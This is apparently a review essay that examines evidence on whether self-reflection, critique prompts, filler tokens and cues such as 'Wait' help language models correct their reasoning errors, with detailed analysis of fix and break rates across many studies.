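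Extraction can favour the three-part prompt too. Suppose the marking software looks for an output tag and, if there isn't one, takes the last number in the response. If a plain chain of thought ends "so 55 rolls remain from the original 84", the software would record 84 as the answer. With the same arithmetic, the three-part prompt would gain a point because the software would take 55 from the output tag.

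### Length without content

A reflection adds text between the question and the answer, and the model does another round of calculation for each added token. Researchers have tested whether this extra calculation helps by itself, using meaningless "filler tokens" such as rows of dots or a count up from one.

*LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a post from Redwood Research, reported that filler tokens did not help the early models GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported the same result on common benchmarks but cautioned that larger models might behave differently.

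Some recent models answer more accurately when given filler tokens. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems that it had to answer without written reasoning. It still scored 50.4% when the prompt didn't explain the filler. Repeating the problem also helped some models, although Preet and colleagues found a small average loss from repeating questions in their multiple-choice tests.

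The position of filler matters, as it does for reasoning. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), models had to recall two numerical facts and add them. Fifty dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting to fifty raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question did not help, which fits the idea that models use the extra tokens to work on the problem.

The kind of filler can matter even more. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Qwen3-235B was about 90.6% accurate at multiplying four-digit numbers without filler. Using Fibonacci numbers as filler raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while lists of animals, fruits or colours brought it close to zero. Every type of filler helped on a variable-counting task, but none helped on an arithmetic task that the model almost always got wrong. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs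 at Inference Time* (2025) likewise found that the best type and amount of filler varied by model, and that smaller models tended to benefit more.

These results suggest that length could cause a gain of several points in a recent model, but they don't measure its effect in the three-part prompt. The filler replaced written reasoning, whereas a reflection comes after the model has already reasoned at length and may have little calculation left to do. A closer test would put the filler after a complete chain of thought and use more than one type, given how a list of animals affected Qwen3-235B's multiplication.

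### Damaging the content

If the content of reasoning matters, damaging it should lower accuracy. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this on worked examples, which are solved problems put in a prompt to show the model how to reason. They replaced half the tokens in the examples with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word with "XXX". In most settings, accuracy on GSM8K and a harder mathematics benchmark did not drop significantly. The largest model tested this way, Qwen2.5-72B, sometimes did as well with half the tokens replaced as with the original examples.

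The examples had seemed useful because the standard software misread many answers from models prompted without them. It took the last number in each response as the answer, but these models often put their answer in a box and then wrote more text. With examples, the models finished in a form the software could read. After Cheng and colleagues corrected the software, prompting without examples did best in most comparisons. Some older or smaller models, such as Llama 2 7B, still benefited from examples.

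The researchers also tried examples written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and concluded that the Qwen models did not learn reflection from them. These experiments all concern text that a developer supplies. A model might ignore a scrambled example and still depend on its own reflection. Researchers can test for that dependence by altering the model's reasoning midway.

In one of their checks, Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors on GSM8K with no worked examples and 182 with eight, but only 91 errors were common to both conditions. About half of its errors therefore changed with the prompt, though neither prompt asked for a critique. Any comparison between prompts could show similar changes. If a researcher switches from a plain prompt to the three-part prompt and 90 wrong answers become right, reflection may not have fixed any of them.

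A more direct test is to remove the critique from a procedure that has one. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues did this in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which describes a method for training less harmful assistants. Their model answered a request, criticised the answer against a written principle, and then revised it. In one comparison, they skipped the critique and asked only for the revision. Including the critique made small models' revisions less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large models. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. For large models, asking for a revision based on a stated principle seems to have been enough to make the answers less harmful.

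Madaan, Tandon and colleagues found critique more useful in *Self-Refine* (2023), which alternates between feedback and revision. They compared specific feedback, generic feedback and no feedback. When the task was to make code run faster, the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, so removing feedback lowered the score only modestly. When the task was to rewrite a review to express the opposite sentiment, the scores were 43.2, 31.2 and 0. Specific feedback can clearly matter when a revision has to meet a goal that the draft missed.

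Both procedures used several calls, with separate prompts for criticism and revision. The comparisons also covered harmlessness, code speed and style. There are many ways to improve a draft in these areas, unlike on a question with one right answer.

### A four-arm test of the three-part prompt

A researcher could separate the sources of any gain from the three-part prompt by giving the same model the same questions under four prompts. The plain prompt asks for a chain of thought and an answer. The neutral prompt uses the three-part prompt's tags, but in the middle section the model describes how the solution is laid out, without judging or redoing any of it. With the retry prompt, the model uses the middle section to solve the problem again from the start, then chooses its final answer. The full prompt is the three-part prompt itself. All four run in a single pass, and the three middle sections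 have the same average length.

The numbers below are invented. They show two ways in which the same total gain could arise.

| Arm | Invented result A | Invented result B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Neutral | 71.0% | 73.0% |
| Retry | 71.5% | 75.0% |
| Full | 74.0% | 74.0% |

The total gain is

full − plain = (neutral − plain) + (retry − neutral) + (full − retry).

In result A, the three-part prompt beats a plain chain of thought by 4.0 points. Labels and extra text contribute 1.0 point, a second attempt contributes 0.5, and asking for a critique instead of another attempt contributes 2.5. In result B, the total gain is also 4.0 points, but labels and extra text contribute 3.0, a second attempt contributes 2.0, and asking for a critique instead subtracts 1.0. In that case, the user would do better to drop the critique and have the model solve the problem twice.

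The differences always add up to the total, so their sum is no evidence that each has been explained correctly. A critique may include a second attempt or only comment on the first, so the last difference compares two uses of the same space. The neutral section is also hard to keep neutral. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026), having Qwen3.5-27B write an intermediate summary before answering questions about cause and effect raised its accuracy from 93.55% to 95.81%. A middle section that restated the useful parts of a solution could help in the same way. Running the test with two neutral tasks would show how much the choice of task matters.

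The researcher should also record the draft answers in each arm, to separate the effect of the written critique from differences already in the drafts.

Detecting a small difference in accuracy takes many questions. If a share *d* of *n* questions is answered correctly in only one of the two arms, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(*d*/*n*). For Llama 3.1 8B in the study by Cheng and colleagues, this happened on 183 of 1,319 questions, which gives a standard error of about 1 point. At that rate, it would take about 5,500 questions for a 1-point difference to equal two standard errors.

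None of the experiments described here includes all four arms. Tao and colleagues compared a fresh second answer with one written in view of the first, but used two calls. Fan's experiment is closer in form because it separates tags from instructions within one response, but every long prompt in it asks for verification, so it cannot show what verification adds. Repeating it with a version that replaces that request with other text of equal length would supply much of the missing comparison.

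## Audits of what models write when told to reflect

Researchers can read a model's reflection and compare its final answer with the draft before it to see whether the answer changed, which a final score doesn't show. The audit closest to the three-part prompt is a small pilot study in which ordinary models had to fill in a written checklist. Two much larger audits mostly cover models during or after reinforcement learning.

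### A checklist inside one generation

In *ReFlect*, Huang (2026) tested two models from 2024, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, with three methods on six kinds of task: software repair, questions about scientific papers, logical deduction, competition mathematics, household planning and questions about financial tables. Ten problems per combination made 360 runs in total.

In the first method, the model reasoned step by step. The second was ReAct, a prompt style for models that use tools, in which the model alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. The third, "Minimal ReFlect", added a five-point checklist to ReAct. After every three steps, the model had to review the state of its work, its consistency, its assumptions and its direction, then decide how to proceed. It wrote these reviews in the same stream of text as its reasoning.

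Huang audited 100 of Qwen's reflections, which must be nearly all of them, since Qwen averaged 1.7 per run over 60 runs. Ninety followed a formula in which Qwen wrote that it had an intermediate result, had found no contradictions or unsupported assumptions and was on track, and then continued. Only eight identified a real problem or led to a change of course, five of them in competition mathematics. All 39 reflections on household planning, scientific papers and financial tables were formulaic. Llama mostly ignored the required format. It wrote no proper reflection in 85% of its runs, and the checklists it improvised were just as repetitive.

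Reflection changed the answer in one of Qwen's 60 runs, from one wrong answer to another, and in none of Llama's 60. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals extend up to 8.9% for Qwen and 6.0% for Llama.

The checklist also had drawbacks. Qwen fell into a loop in 7% of its runs and Llama in 23%, while loops almost never occurred with the other two methods. Typically the model reached an answer, wrote a question about whether it was correct, restated the answer, and kept repeating this until it ran out of space. The checklist lengthened the output by 30% to 60%, and a quarter of Llama's runs hit the length limit.

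By another of Huang's measures, 52% of Qwen's checklist runs contained a contradiction, compared with 10% for ReAct alone. Huang describes this as more contradiction detection. But the standard reflection includes the words "No contradictions", so the measure may just have picked up the checklist's wording.

The accuracy figures are less informative than the audit. The published scores contain small exceptions to Huang's claim that the checklist never outperformed either of the other methods on any task. In household planning, for example, Qwen listed 93% of the required actions with the checklist and 90% with plain ReAct. In competition mathematics, the two models together solved none of their 20 problems with the checklist, two with ReAct and three with direct reasoning. The financial scores look unreliable. With direct reasoning, each model got one question in ten right in the pilot, but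 Llama scored 78% and Qwen 82% on 50 such questions in the main experiments. Huang mentions rescoring that dataset at some point.

Most of the drafts in this pilot were wrong, so their accuracy doesn't justify the formulaic approvals. On mathematics and logic, 33 of the 40 checklist runs ended in a wrong answer, and reflection fixed none of the wrong drafts. With no fixes in 33 runs, the true fix rate could still be as high as about 10%.

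### Whether one stream can both think and audit

Huang blames one design mistake, making the model "both thinker and auditor in the same generation stream". The pilot can't establish this, because it had no comparison in which the same model filled in the same checklist in a separate call. The checklist also interrupted the work at fixed intervals, whether or not there was anything to review, and five fixed headings encourage stock answers. ReAct may also have been a poor fit for some of the tasks. A free-form reflection at the end of a chain of thought, as in the three-part prompt, avoids some of these problems, but the model still reasons and reviews in the same stream.

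Huang's later experiments do bear on the explanation, because they took the checking out of the stream. Nine different checkers each judged answers to 300 problems per model. Some relied on the model's own verbal judgement, others on running code or applying fixed rules, and one was a different model, GPT-4o-mini, which saw only the problem and the answer. The rate at which they wrongly approved answers was high throughout:

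| Checker | Answers by Llama | Answers by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal check | 76% | 90% |
| Check by running code | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 90% |
| Check with access to the correct answer, plus fixed rules | 87% | 87% |

GPT-4o-mini, used as an outside checker, did no better than the verbal check. It should have done much better if the shared stream were the main problem. GPT-4o-mini is a fairly weak model, and a stronger one might have done better. Still, these results fit the simpler explanation that models of this class are bad at judging answers to such problems, whether inside the shared stream or outside it.

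The percentages are hard to interpret. Huang defines the rate as the fraction of problems on which the checker approved a wrong answer. One checker reached 98% with Llama, which does not fit easily with that definition because Llama's average score in the same experiment was 18%. If the rate is the share of approved answers that were wrong, a checker that approved everything would score about 80%, the share of all answers that were wrong. If it is the share of wrong answers that were approved, the checkers missed at least three-quarters of the errors. Neither reading explains the last row of the table, where the checker could see the correct answer. Such a checker should reject almost every wrong answer, so the measure or the checker may have been faulty.

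Reflections triggered by a checker also rarely led to a right answer. The success rate was usually 11% to 16%, and the exceptions, 22% and 44%, came from nine attempts each.

### What reasoning models do after their first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, counted reflections on a much larger scale. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The questions came from five mathematics datasets, of which MATH-500 was the easiest and two years of AIME, an American school competition, were the hardest. These models reflect without being told to, so the results apply only indirectly to models prompted to reflect.

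Kang and colleagues found the draft answers by having another language model read the numbered lines of each response and record every line that stated an answer or left only a trivial step before one, such as taking a remainder. Separate software checked whether the answers were right. The researchers counted the text between one answer and the next as a reflection. Human annotators checked 426 of the extracted answers and accepted 94%.

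More than 90% of the reflections confirmed an answer the model had already given, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Average accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 points from the first answer in a response to the last, depending on the model. The reflections took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens. The models reflected more on easier problems. Qwen3-8B, for example, stated an answer 6.9 times per response on MATH-500 and 4.3 times on the harder AIME 2024.

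Since most reflections change nothing, Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect the first answer in Qwen3-8B's reasoning and stopped the reasoning there. This reduced token use by 29.9% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. They then added a second small model that predicted from the question alone whether reflection was likely to help. If so, the reasoning continued to the third answer. With this addition, token use was 24.5% lower than with full reasoning, and average accuracy was 81.8%.

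That may be a good trade for a developer who pays by the token, but it doesn't show that the reflections were useless. A fall in accuracy from 84.7% to 81.8% means about 19% more wrong answers. Stopping at the first answer lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, which is close to the 3.5 points that Qwen3-8B gained after its first answer in the uncut responses.

Training on examples with more reflection also improved models, mainly by making their first answers better rather than by teaching them to correct mistakes. Kang and colleagues cut reasoning examples off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, kept the total number of training tokens equal, and trained two ordinary models on each set. Models trained on the longest examples scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this, and better reflection for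 0.3. In another experiment, they varied the share of training examples in which a reflection corrected an error, from none to all. The chance that a model would follow a wrong answer with a right one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no clear trend.

Counting only changes made after the first answer misses any error the model catches before it. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examined these earlier checks in reasoning models and found that where a check led to an explicit correction, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. A model that followed the three-part template closely would also do much of its checking before stating an answer, so the count would miss those checks too.

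### Why the fix rate matters more

A reflection should confirm the draft when the draft is right. If 95% of drafts are right, a perfect critic would confirm 95% of them and a critic that approved everything would confirm 100%, so the two would look similar in an audit that counts confirmations. They differ only in their fix rate on the wrong drafts, which is 100% for the perfect critic and zero for the other.

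Another problem with Kang and colleagues' figure of less than 2% is that it is a share of reflections, not of responses. If a model states a wrong answer, corrects it, then confirms the new answer four times, it has fixed its only error, but only one of its five reflections counts as corrective.

Kang and colleagues did publish the accuracy of first and final answers, and these put a floor under the fix rate. Breaks can only lower the final accuracy, so if *p* is again the draft accuracy and *f* the fix rate,

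*f* ≥ (final accuracy − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

The table applies this to two of the eight models.

| Dataset | Qwen3-8B, first → final | Minimum fix rate | DeepSeek-R1-0528, first → final | Minimum fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% → 82.1% | 2% | 89.6% → 90.0% | 4% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% → 70.8% | 9% | 85.8% → 86.2% | 3% |
| AMC | 91.6% → 92.8% | 14% | 96.4% → 95.8% | 0% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% → 80.3% | 28% | 78.4% → 82.6% | 19% |
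| MATH-500 | 92.2% → 97.4% | 67% | 95.2% → 98.4% | 67% |

On MATH-500, both models apparently corrected at least two-thirds of their wrong first answers, even though the "mostly under 2% corrective" figure comes from the same responses. On AIME, the lower bound on that share is close to zero, which could mean that the models corrected very few wrong answers or that they changed about as many correct answers to wrong ones.

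The MATH-500 figure probably overstates self-correction. Only 7.8% of Qwen3-8B's first answers there were wrong, while the annotators rejected about 6% of extracted answers overall. Some of the "wrong drafts" may therefore have been intermediate results that the extractor mistook for answers. For example, if a question asks for all solutions, a line giving the first one found could count as a wrong draft, and finding the rest would then look like a correction.

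*REIN* (2026), which describes a method that combines reflection with the option of not answering, gives the counts directly. Of 747 wrong drafts, 82 became right after reflection, a fix rate of 11.0%. Of 2,454 right drafts, 22 became wrong, a break rate of 0.9%. The fixes amount to only 2.6% of all 3,201 drafts, so an audit of this method could also report that reflection rarely corrects anything, even though fixes outnumbered breaks by almost four to one. Reflection did not correct 89% of the wrong drafts, which is not visible from the low break rate alone.

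### Changes of plan in the middle of reasoning

Reasoning models sometimes write "wait" and switch to another approach, and people often take this as a sign of insight. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million responses to see whether such switches help. Most came from small Qwen and Llama models at successive stages of reinforcement learning. The tasks were cryptic crossword clues, MATH-500, and Rush Hour, a puzzle solved by sliding vehicles around a grid to free one car.

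Their mathematics prompt has much in common with the three-part prompt. It requires reasoning and an answer in separate tagged sections of one response, a review of the steps if the model spots an error, and a final check against the conditions of the problem. But it has no separate reflection section, and it caps the response at 750 tokens, which leaves little room for the model to start again.

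The researchers detected shifts in two stages. Software first searched the reasoning for cue phrases such as "wait", "actually" or "I was wrong". If it found one, the researchers used GPT-4o to check whether the model had materially revised its earlier plan, for instance by rejecting a hypothesis or switching methods. They counted doubtful cases as no shift. On 20 test examples, GPT-4o's labels matched the human majority 90% of the time, though the annotators agreed with one another only 70% of the time.

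This detector targets something narrower than error correction. The annotators' instructions excluded small arithmetic fixes, so the corrected multiplication in Run A of the bakery example would not have counted as a shift. Cue words are also an unreliable guide to reflection in general. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, blocked two small reasoning models from writing words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe". The larger model often kept checking its work using different words. Its accuracy rose from 63.7% to 66.0% on a broad reasoning benchmark and fell from 91.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K. The unreliability of cue words may not have affected the shift counts much, since human annotators found no shifts in 100 responses without cue words from the smallest Qwen model.

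Shifts appeared in 6.3% of all responses, and the responses containing them were usually wrong. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, which supplied most of the data, responses with a shift were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the others. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because about 83% of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. On MATH-500 alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%, and this 18-point gap shrank to about 8 points when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro adjusted for the problem and the sampling temperature. On crosswords, responses with a shift were right more often (20.1% against 9.6%), but the difference was not significant after the same adjustment.

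None of this shows that shifting lowers accuracy. A model is more likely to change its plan when the first one is going badly, which can happen in one attempt at a problem and not in another. Responses with a shift might have done even worse without it. To find out, a researcher would have to remove the shift and let the model continue from the same point.

The study also covers two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, with similar results on MATH-500. GPT-4o was right in 33.8% of responses with a shift and 65.8% of those without one. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 20.4% and 54.3%. But the DeepSeek-R1 results are odd. Its shift rate is 0.25% or less in the main text but about 5% in the detailed results. Its accuracy is also far below the 98.4% that a later version of the model reached on MATH-500 in the study by Kang and colleagues. The length limit in the prompt may be partly responsible.

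In a separate experiment, the researchers sent each mathematics problem again with an added sentence telling the model to reconsider and think step by step. The second call makes this experiment less like the three-part prompt, but they counted the changes in both directions, which is enough to calculate the fix and break rates.

| Model | First accuracy | Fix rate | Break rate | Second accuracy |
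|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 23.3% | 22.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 33.9% | 16.8% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 21.8% | 37.1% | 40.0% |

Qwen2.5-1.5B was about as likely to make a right answer wrong as to correct a wrong one, but its accuracy rose 8.4 points because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Llama 3.1 8B corrected nearly the same share of its wrong answers but made far more of its right ones wrong, and its accuracy fell 4.2 points.

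## Experiments on where the critique is placed

The three-part prompt puts the critique in the same generation as the draft. A developer could instead request it in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a fresh context where the reviewer sees the result but not the reasoning behind it. If Huang is right that a model cannot both reason and check its reasoning in one stream of text, moving the critique should help. Some researchers have moved it, while others have kept it in the same generation and changed the wording that prompts it.

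### Hiding the draft from the verifier

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) tested a method with four steps. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check the facts in the draft, answers those questions, and writes a revised answer. In the paper's example, a model asked for politicians born in New York lists Hillary Clinton. When it then answers a question about where she was born, it gives Chicago, and it leaves her out of the final list.

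The versions of the method differ in what text the model is given when it answers the checking questions. The joint version uses one prompt, which includes the draft, to generate both the questions and their answers. The two-step version answers the questions in a second prompt that leaves out the draft. The factored version also leaves out the draft, and it answers each question in a separate prompt so that the answers can't influence one another. For biographies, the researchers also tried adding a cross-check, which used further prompts to compare each answer with the draft and flag contradictions.

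| Version | Lists from Wikidata | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Questions with several answers | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | not tested | not tested |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7 |
| Factored with cross-check | not tested | not tested | not tested | 71.4 |

The list scores are precision, the share of listed names that are correct. The third column gives F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of correct answers that the model found). The biography score is the percentage of stated facts that an automatic checker marked as supported.

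The joint version, which keeps the draft in view during checking, is the closest to the three-part prompt. It improved on the draft in all four tasks. Depending on the task, its gain was between 30% and 80% of that of the factored version, which hides the draft.

A model that can see its draft while checking it may repeat the draft's errors. If the draft implies that Clinton was born in New York, the model is more likely to answer "New York" to the checking question. Without the draft, the model has to rely on what it learned in training, which may be more accurate than what it wrote. On the Wikidata task, only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly.

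The form of the question matters for the same reason. On the Wikipedia lists, the factored version scored 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions, which repeated the claim to the model. In the joint version, where the model could already see the claim, both kinds scored 0.15. The differences are small and the test had only 55 questions, but the results fit the explanation.

Much of the improvement on lists came from deleting names. On the Wikidata task, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38. Deleting part of an answer can't improve it on an arithmetic problem. The scores are mostly of historical interest because they come from Llama 65B, an early 2023 model that needed worked examples to follow the procedure.

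### A fresh session against a second look

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested review placement with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model produced 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. The same model then reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions.

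| Review | What the reviewer sees | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Single review in the same session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | The original request and the artifact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

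Song first reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives, then rechecked the records and narrowed the claim. In one run of the single same-session review, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that the model had produced them, so he dropped the run. In the updated analysis, the fresh session significantly beat a second review in the same session (*p* = .004), but its advantage over a single same-session review was not significant (*p* = .26). With the dropped run included, the fresh session would have significantly beaten all three.

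Even the surviving result, the fresh session's lead over the second same-session review, depends heavily on the first run. The lead was 18.5 points in that run, 2.5 in the next, and −0.2 in the last. The model also reviewed in Korean in the original session but in English in the fresh one. English may have helped it reason, but may also have lowered its score, because the scoring software compared its findings with Korean descriptions of the errors.

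The reviewer missed more than 70% of the planted errors on average in every condition, so a fresh context did not make it a good critic. In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave the same artifacts to GPT-5.4, whose F1 did not differ significantly from that of a fresh Claude session. The two models found partly different errors, and one review by each found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh Claude reviews. However, the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain over Claude alone may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

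### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, kept the error the same and changed only who appeared to have made it. Chat models receive text with labels that mark whether the user or the model wrote each part. In one condition, Tsui put a wrong answer or solution in the user's message, and the model responded to it. In the other, Tsui put the same text in the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it, and let the model continue. The score was the share of cases in which the model reached the right answer. The self-correction blind spot is then

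blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn).

A blind spot of 0% means the model does equally well in both conditions, and 100% means it never recovers from an error in its own turn. Across 14 models with public weights and no built-in reasoning, the average was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of two commercial models that Tsui tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

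Tsui then added a single word after the error in the model's turn. Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table gives the average accuracy on three sets of errors: errors on trivial questions, errors planted in solutions to school arithmetic problems, and real errors from other language models' solutions.

| Condition | Trivial questions | School arithmetic | Genuine model mistakes |
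|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Same, followed by "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| Same, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Error in the user's turn | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

These gains are large for a one-word change, and they occurred within a single stream of text. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a model can't think and check its own work in the same stream.

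Part of the effect may come from making the model continue. When the error is in the user's message, the model writes a new response and can solve the problem from the start, but an error in its own turn often comes with a finished answer, after which it may stop. Adding any word makes it continue. The choice of word matters too, since on school arithmetic, adding "Wait" led to scores about 19 points higher than adding "But" or "However". Testing a neutral continuation such as "In other words" would help to show how much of the gain depends on a word that expresses doubt.

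Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In ordinary instruction-tuning datasets, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large datasets of reasoning-model output, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training data made up only of polished answers includes little text in which a writer stops and contradicts an earlier statement. Tsui also found a direction in the hidden states of two models that affects correction, but "Wait" seems to work mostly through a different mechanism.

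In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment in which every condition, like the three-part prompt, instructed the model to audit the work. They started with a wrong claim in the model's own reasoning and repeated it word for word as a user message, a tool's result or a stored memory. When the claim appeared only in the reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B explicitly rejected it in none of 30 arithmetic problems, and Qwen2.5-72B rejected it in 16.7%. When the claim was repeated as a memory, Llama rejected it in 86.7% of problems and Qwen in 70.0%.

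Final accuracy did not improve, because the models often worked out the right answer anyway without mentioning the mistake. A researcher who only reads the reflections would miss those corrections. Repeating the claim changes its apparent author, but it also separates one wrong statement from the rest of the reasoning, so the model no longer has to find it. In a further test on Qwen2.5-72B, Chen and colleagues found that setting the claim apart without a new label accounted for some of the increase.

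### A mathematical account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. As a model writes, its internal state at each step depends on its state at the step before. They multiply the matrices that describe how a small disturbance passes from one step to the next, and take the spectral radius of the product, ρ, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If ρ is below 1, a disturbance caused by an error eventually dies away. If ρ is 1 or more, the error persists and shapes the model's later judgements. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that the blind spot exists exactly when ρ ≥ 1, and that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction if its relative effect on the internal state exceeds

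κ* = (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

The formula fails when ρ is above 1, the only range in which Petrova and Vejsiu's theory allows a blind spot. The threshold is then negative, so any word should trigger correction, and they themselves call the threshold vacuous. To explain the success of "Wait", they use ρ = 0.95, where their theory predicts no blind spot.

The paper's measurements are also inconsistent. It reports an average blind spot of 64.5% without intervention across four text models, the same figure Tsui found for a different set of 14 models. But its separate figures for the four are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average 35.7%. The paper doesn't establish that errors persist in a model's internal state, though the idea may still be worth testing.

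### Why a reflection raises some pass rates and lowers others

Average accuracy after a cue doesn't show what happens on individual problems. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, tracked the chance of a right answer across successive reflections on problems from the 2025 AIME competition. After the model gave a final answer, the researchers reopened its thinking section with the word "Wait", let it reflect for up to 100 or 1,000 tokens, and added a phrase prompting a new final answer. They sampled 20 completions from that point and recorded the share that were right, called the pass rate. Then they repeated the procedure.

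On some problems, the pass rate rose from below 5% to nearly 100% within a few rounds, while on others it stayed the same or fell. With 20 samples, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points, so many of the smaller changes could be noise, but the rises to nearly 100% are too large for that. As Wolf and colleagues acknowledge, the model could also do new work on the problem while it reflected, so the gains don't all come from criticism.

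Their theory explains how the location of the criticism could produce such different results. It treats a solution as a chain of steps, each chosen from several options. A reflection marks one step as wrong, and the model becomes less likely to choose that step again. If ℓ₀ is the step's original score and *n* is the number of times that reflections have marked it, the new score is

ℓ = ℓ₀ − η*n*,

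where η sets the strength of the update. Each mark multiplies the step's odds against the unmarked alternatives by *e*^(−η). With η = 0.5, the value in the researchers' simulations, the odds fall by about 39% each time.

A problem with ten steps and three options at each has 59,049 possible solutions. Rejecting a wrong first step rules out 19,683 of them, while rejecting a wrong last step rules out only one. Wolf and colleagues prove that if reflections reliably find the earliest error, the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with the number of steps, whereas sampling solutions independently can take exponentially many attempts. If reflections find only errors in the second half of the chain, the chance of choosing the right first step may not improve until the number of failed attempts is exponential in the number of steps.

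In the theory, a reflection that makes the model more likely to take a wrong step by endorsing it always lowers the chance of a correct solution. A reflection that approves a wrong draft could therefore be worse than no reflection, if the approval makes the model more likely to keep the error.

One of the theory's assumptions is that a model never resumes from a step it has already rejected, but small reasoning models often do. Wolf and colleagues found such loops in 83% of failed attempts by a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 44% of those by a 14-billion-parameter model when the models always picked the most likely token. Random sampling reduced the figures to 48% and 28%.

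Models can also misidentify where an error is. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, models were less likely to correct an error when given their own guess about its location. GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5%, and Claude's from 29.1% to 12.8%. An instruction to name the faulty step could likewise reduce correction if the model names the wrong one.

### Why short cues and checklists give different results

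Tsui's results seem to clash with the ReFlect pilot, in which written checklists changed only one of 120 final answers. In Tsui's tests on real mistakes by other models, "Wait" raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy from 15.4% to 43.8% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 24.6% to 46.0%. The ReFlect pilot also tested both models, so the choice of models can't explain the difference.

The most likely reason is that errors can be planted in problems the model would otherwise solve easily, whereas a model's own errors tend to occur on problems it finds hard. Tsui also took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as the user's text. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the test. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model has the knowledge to catch. Some of those corrections may be lucky second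 attempts, though, since the model could solve the problem again. A fix rate this low would be compatible with the pilot, in which reflection fixed nothing.

The model's confidence may add to the difference. When a model always picks the most likely token, every token in its own mistake is one it rated most likely. It might never have written the planted mistake, and could reject it as implausible without checking anything. To test this, a researcher could compare how often the model corrects planted mistakes and its own mistakes when it had given both similar probabilities.

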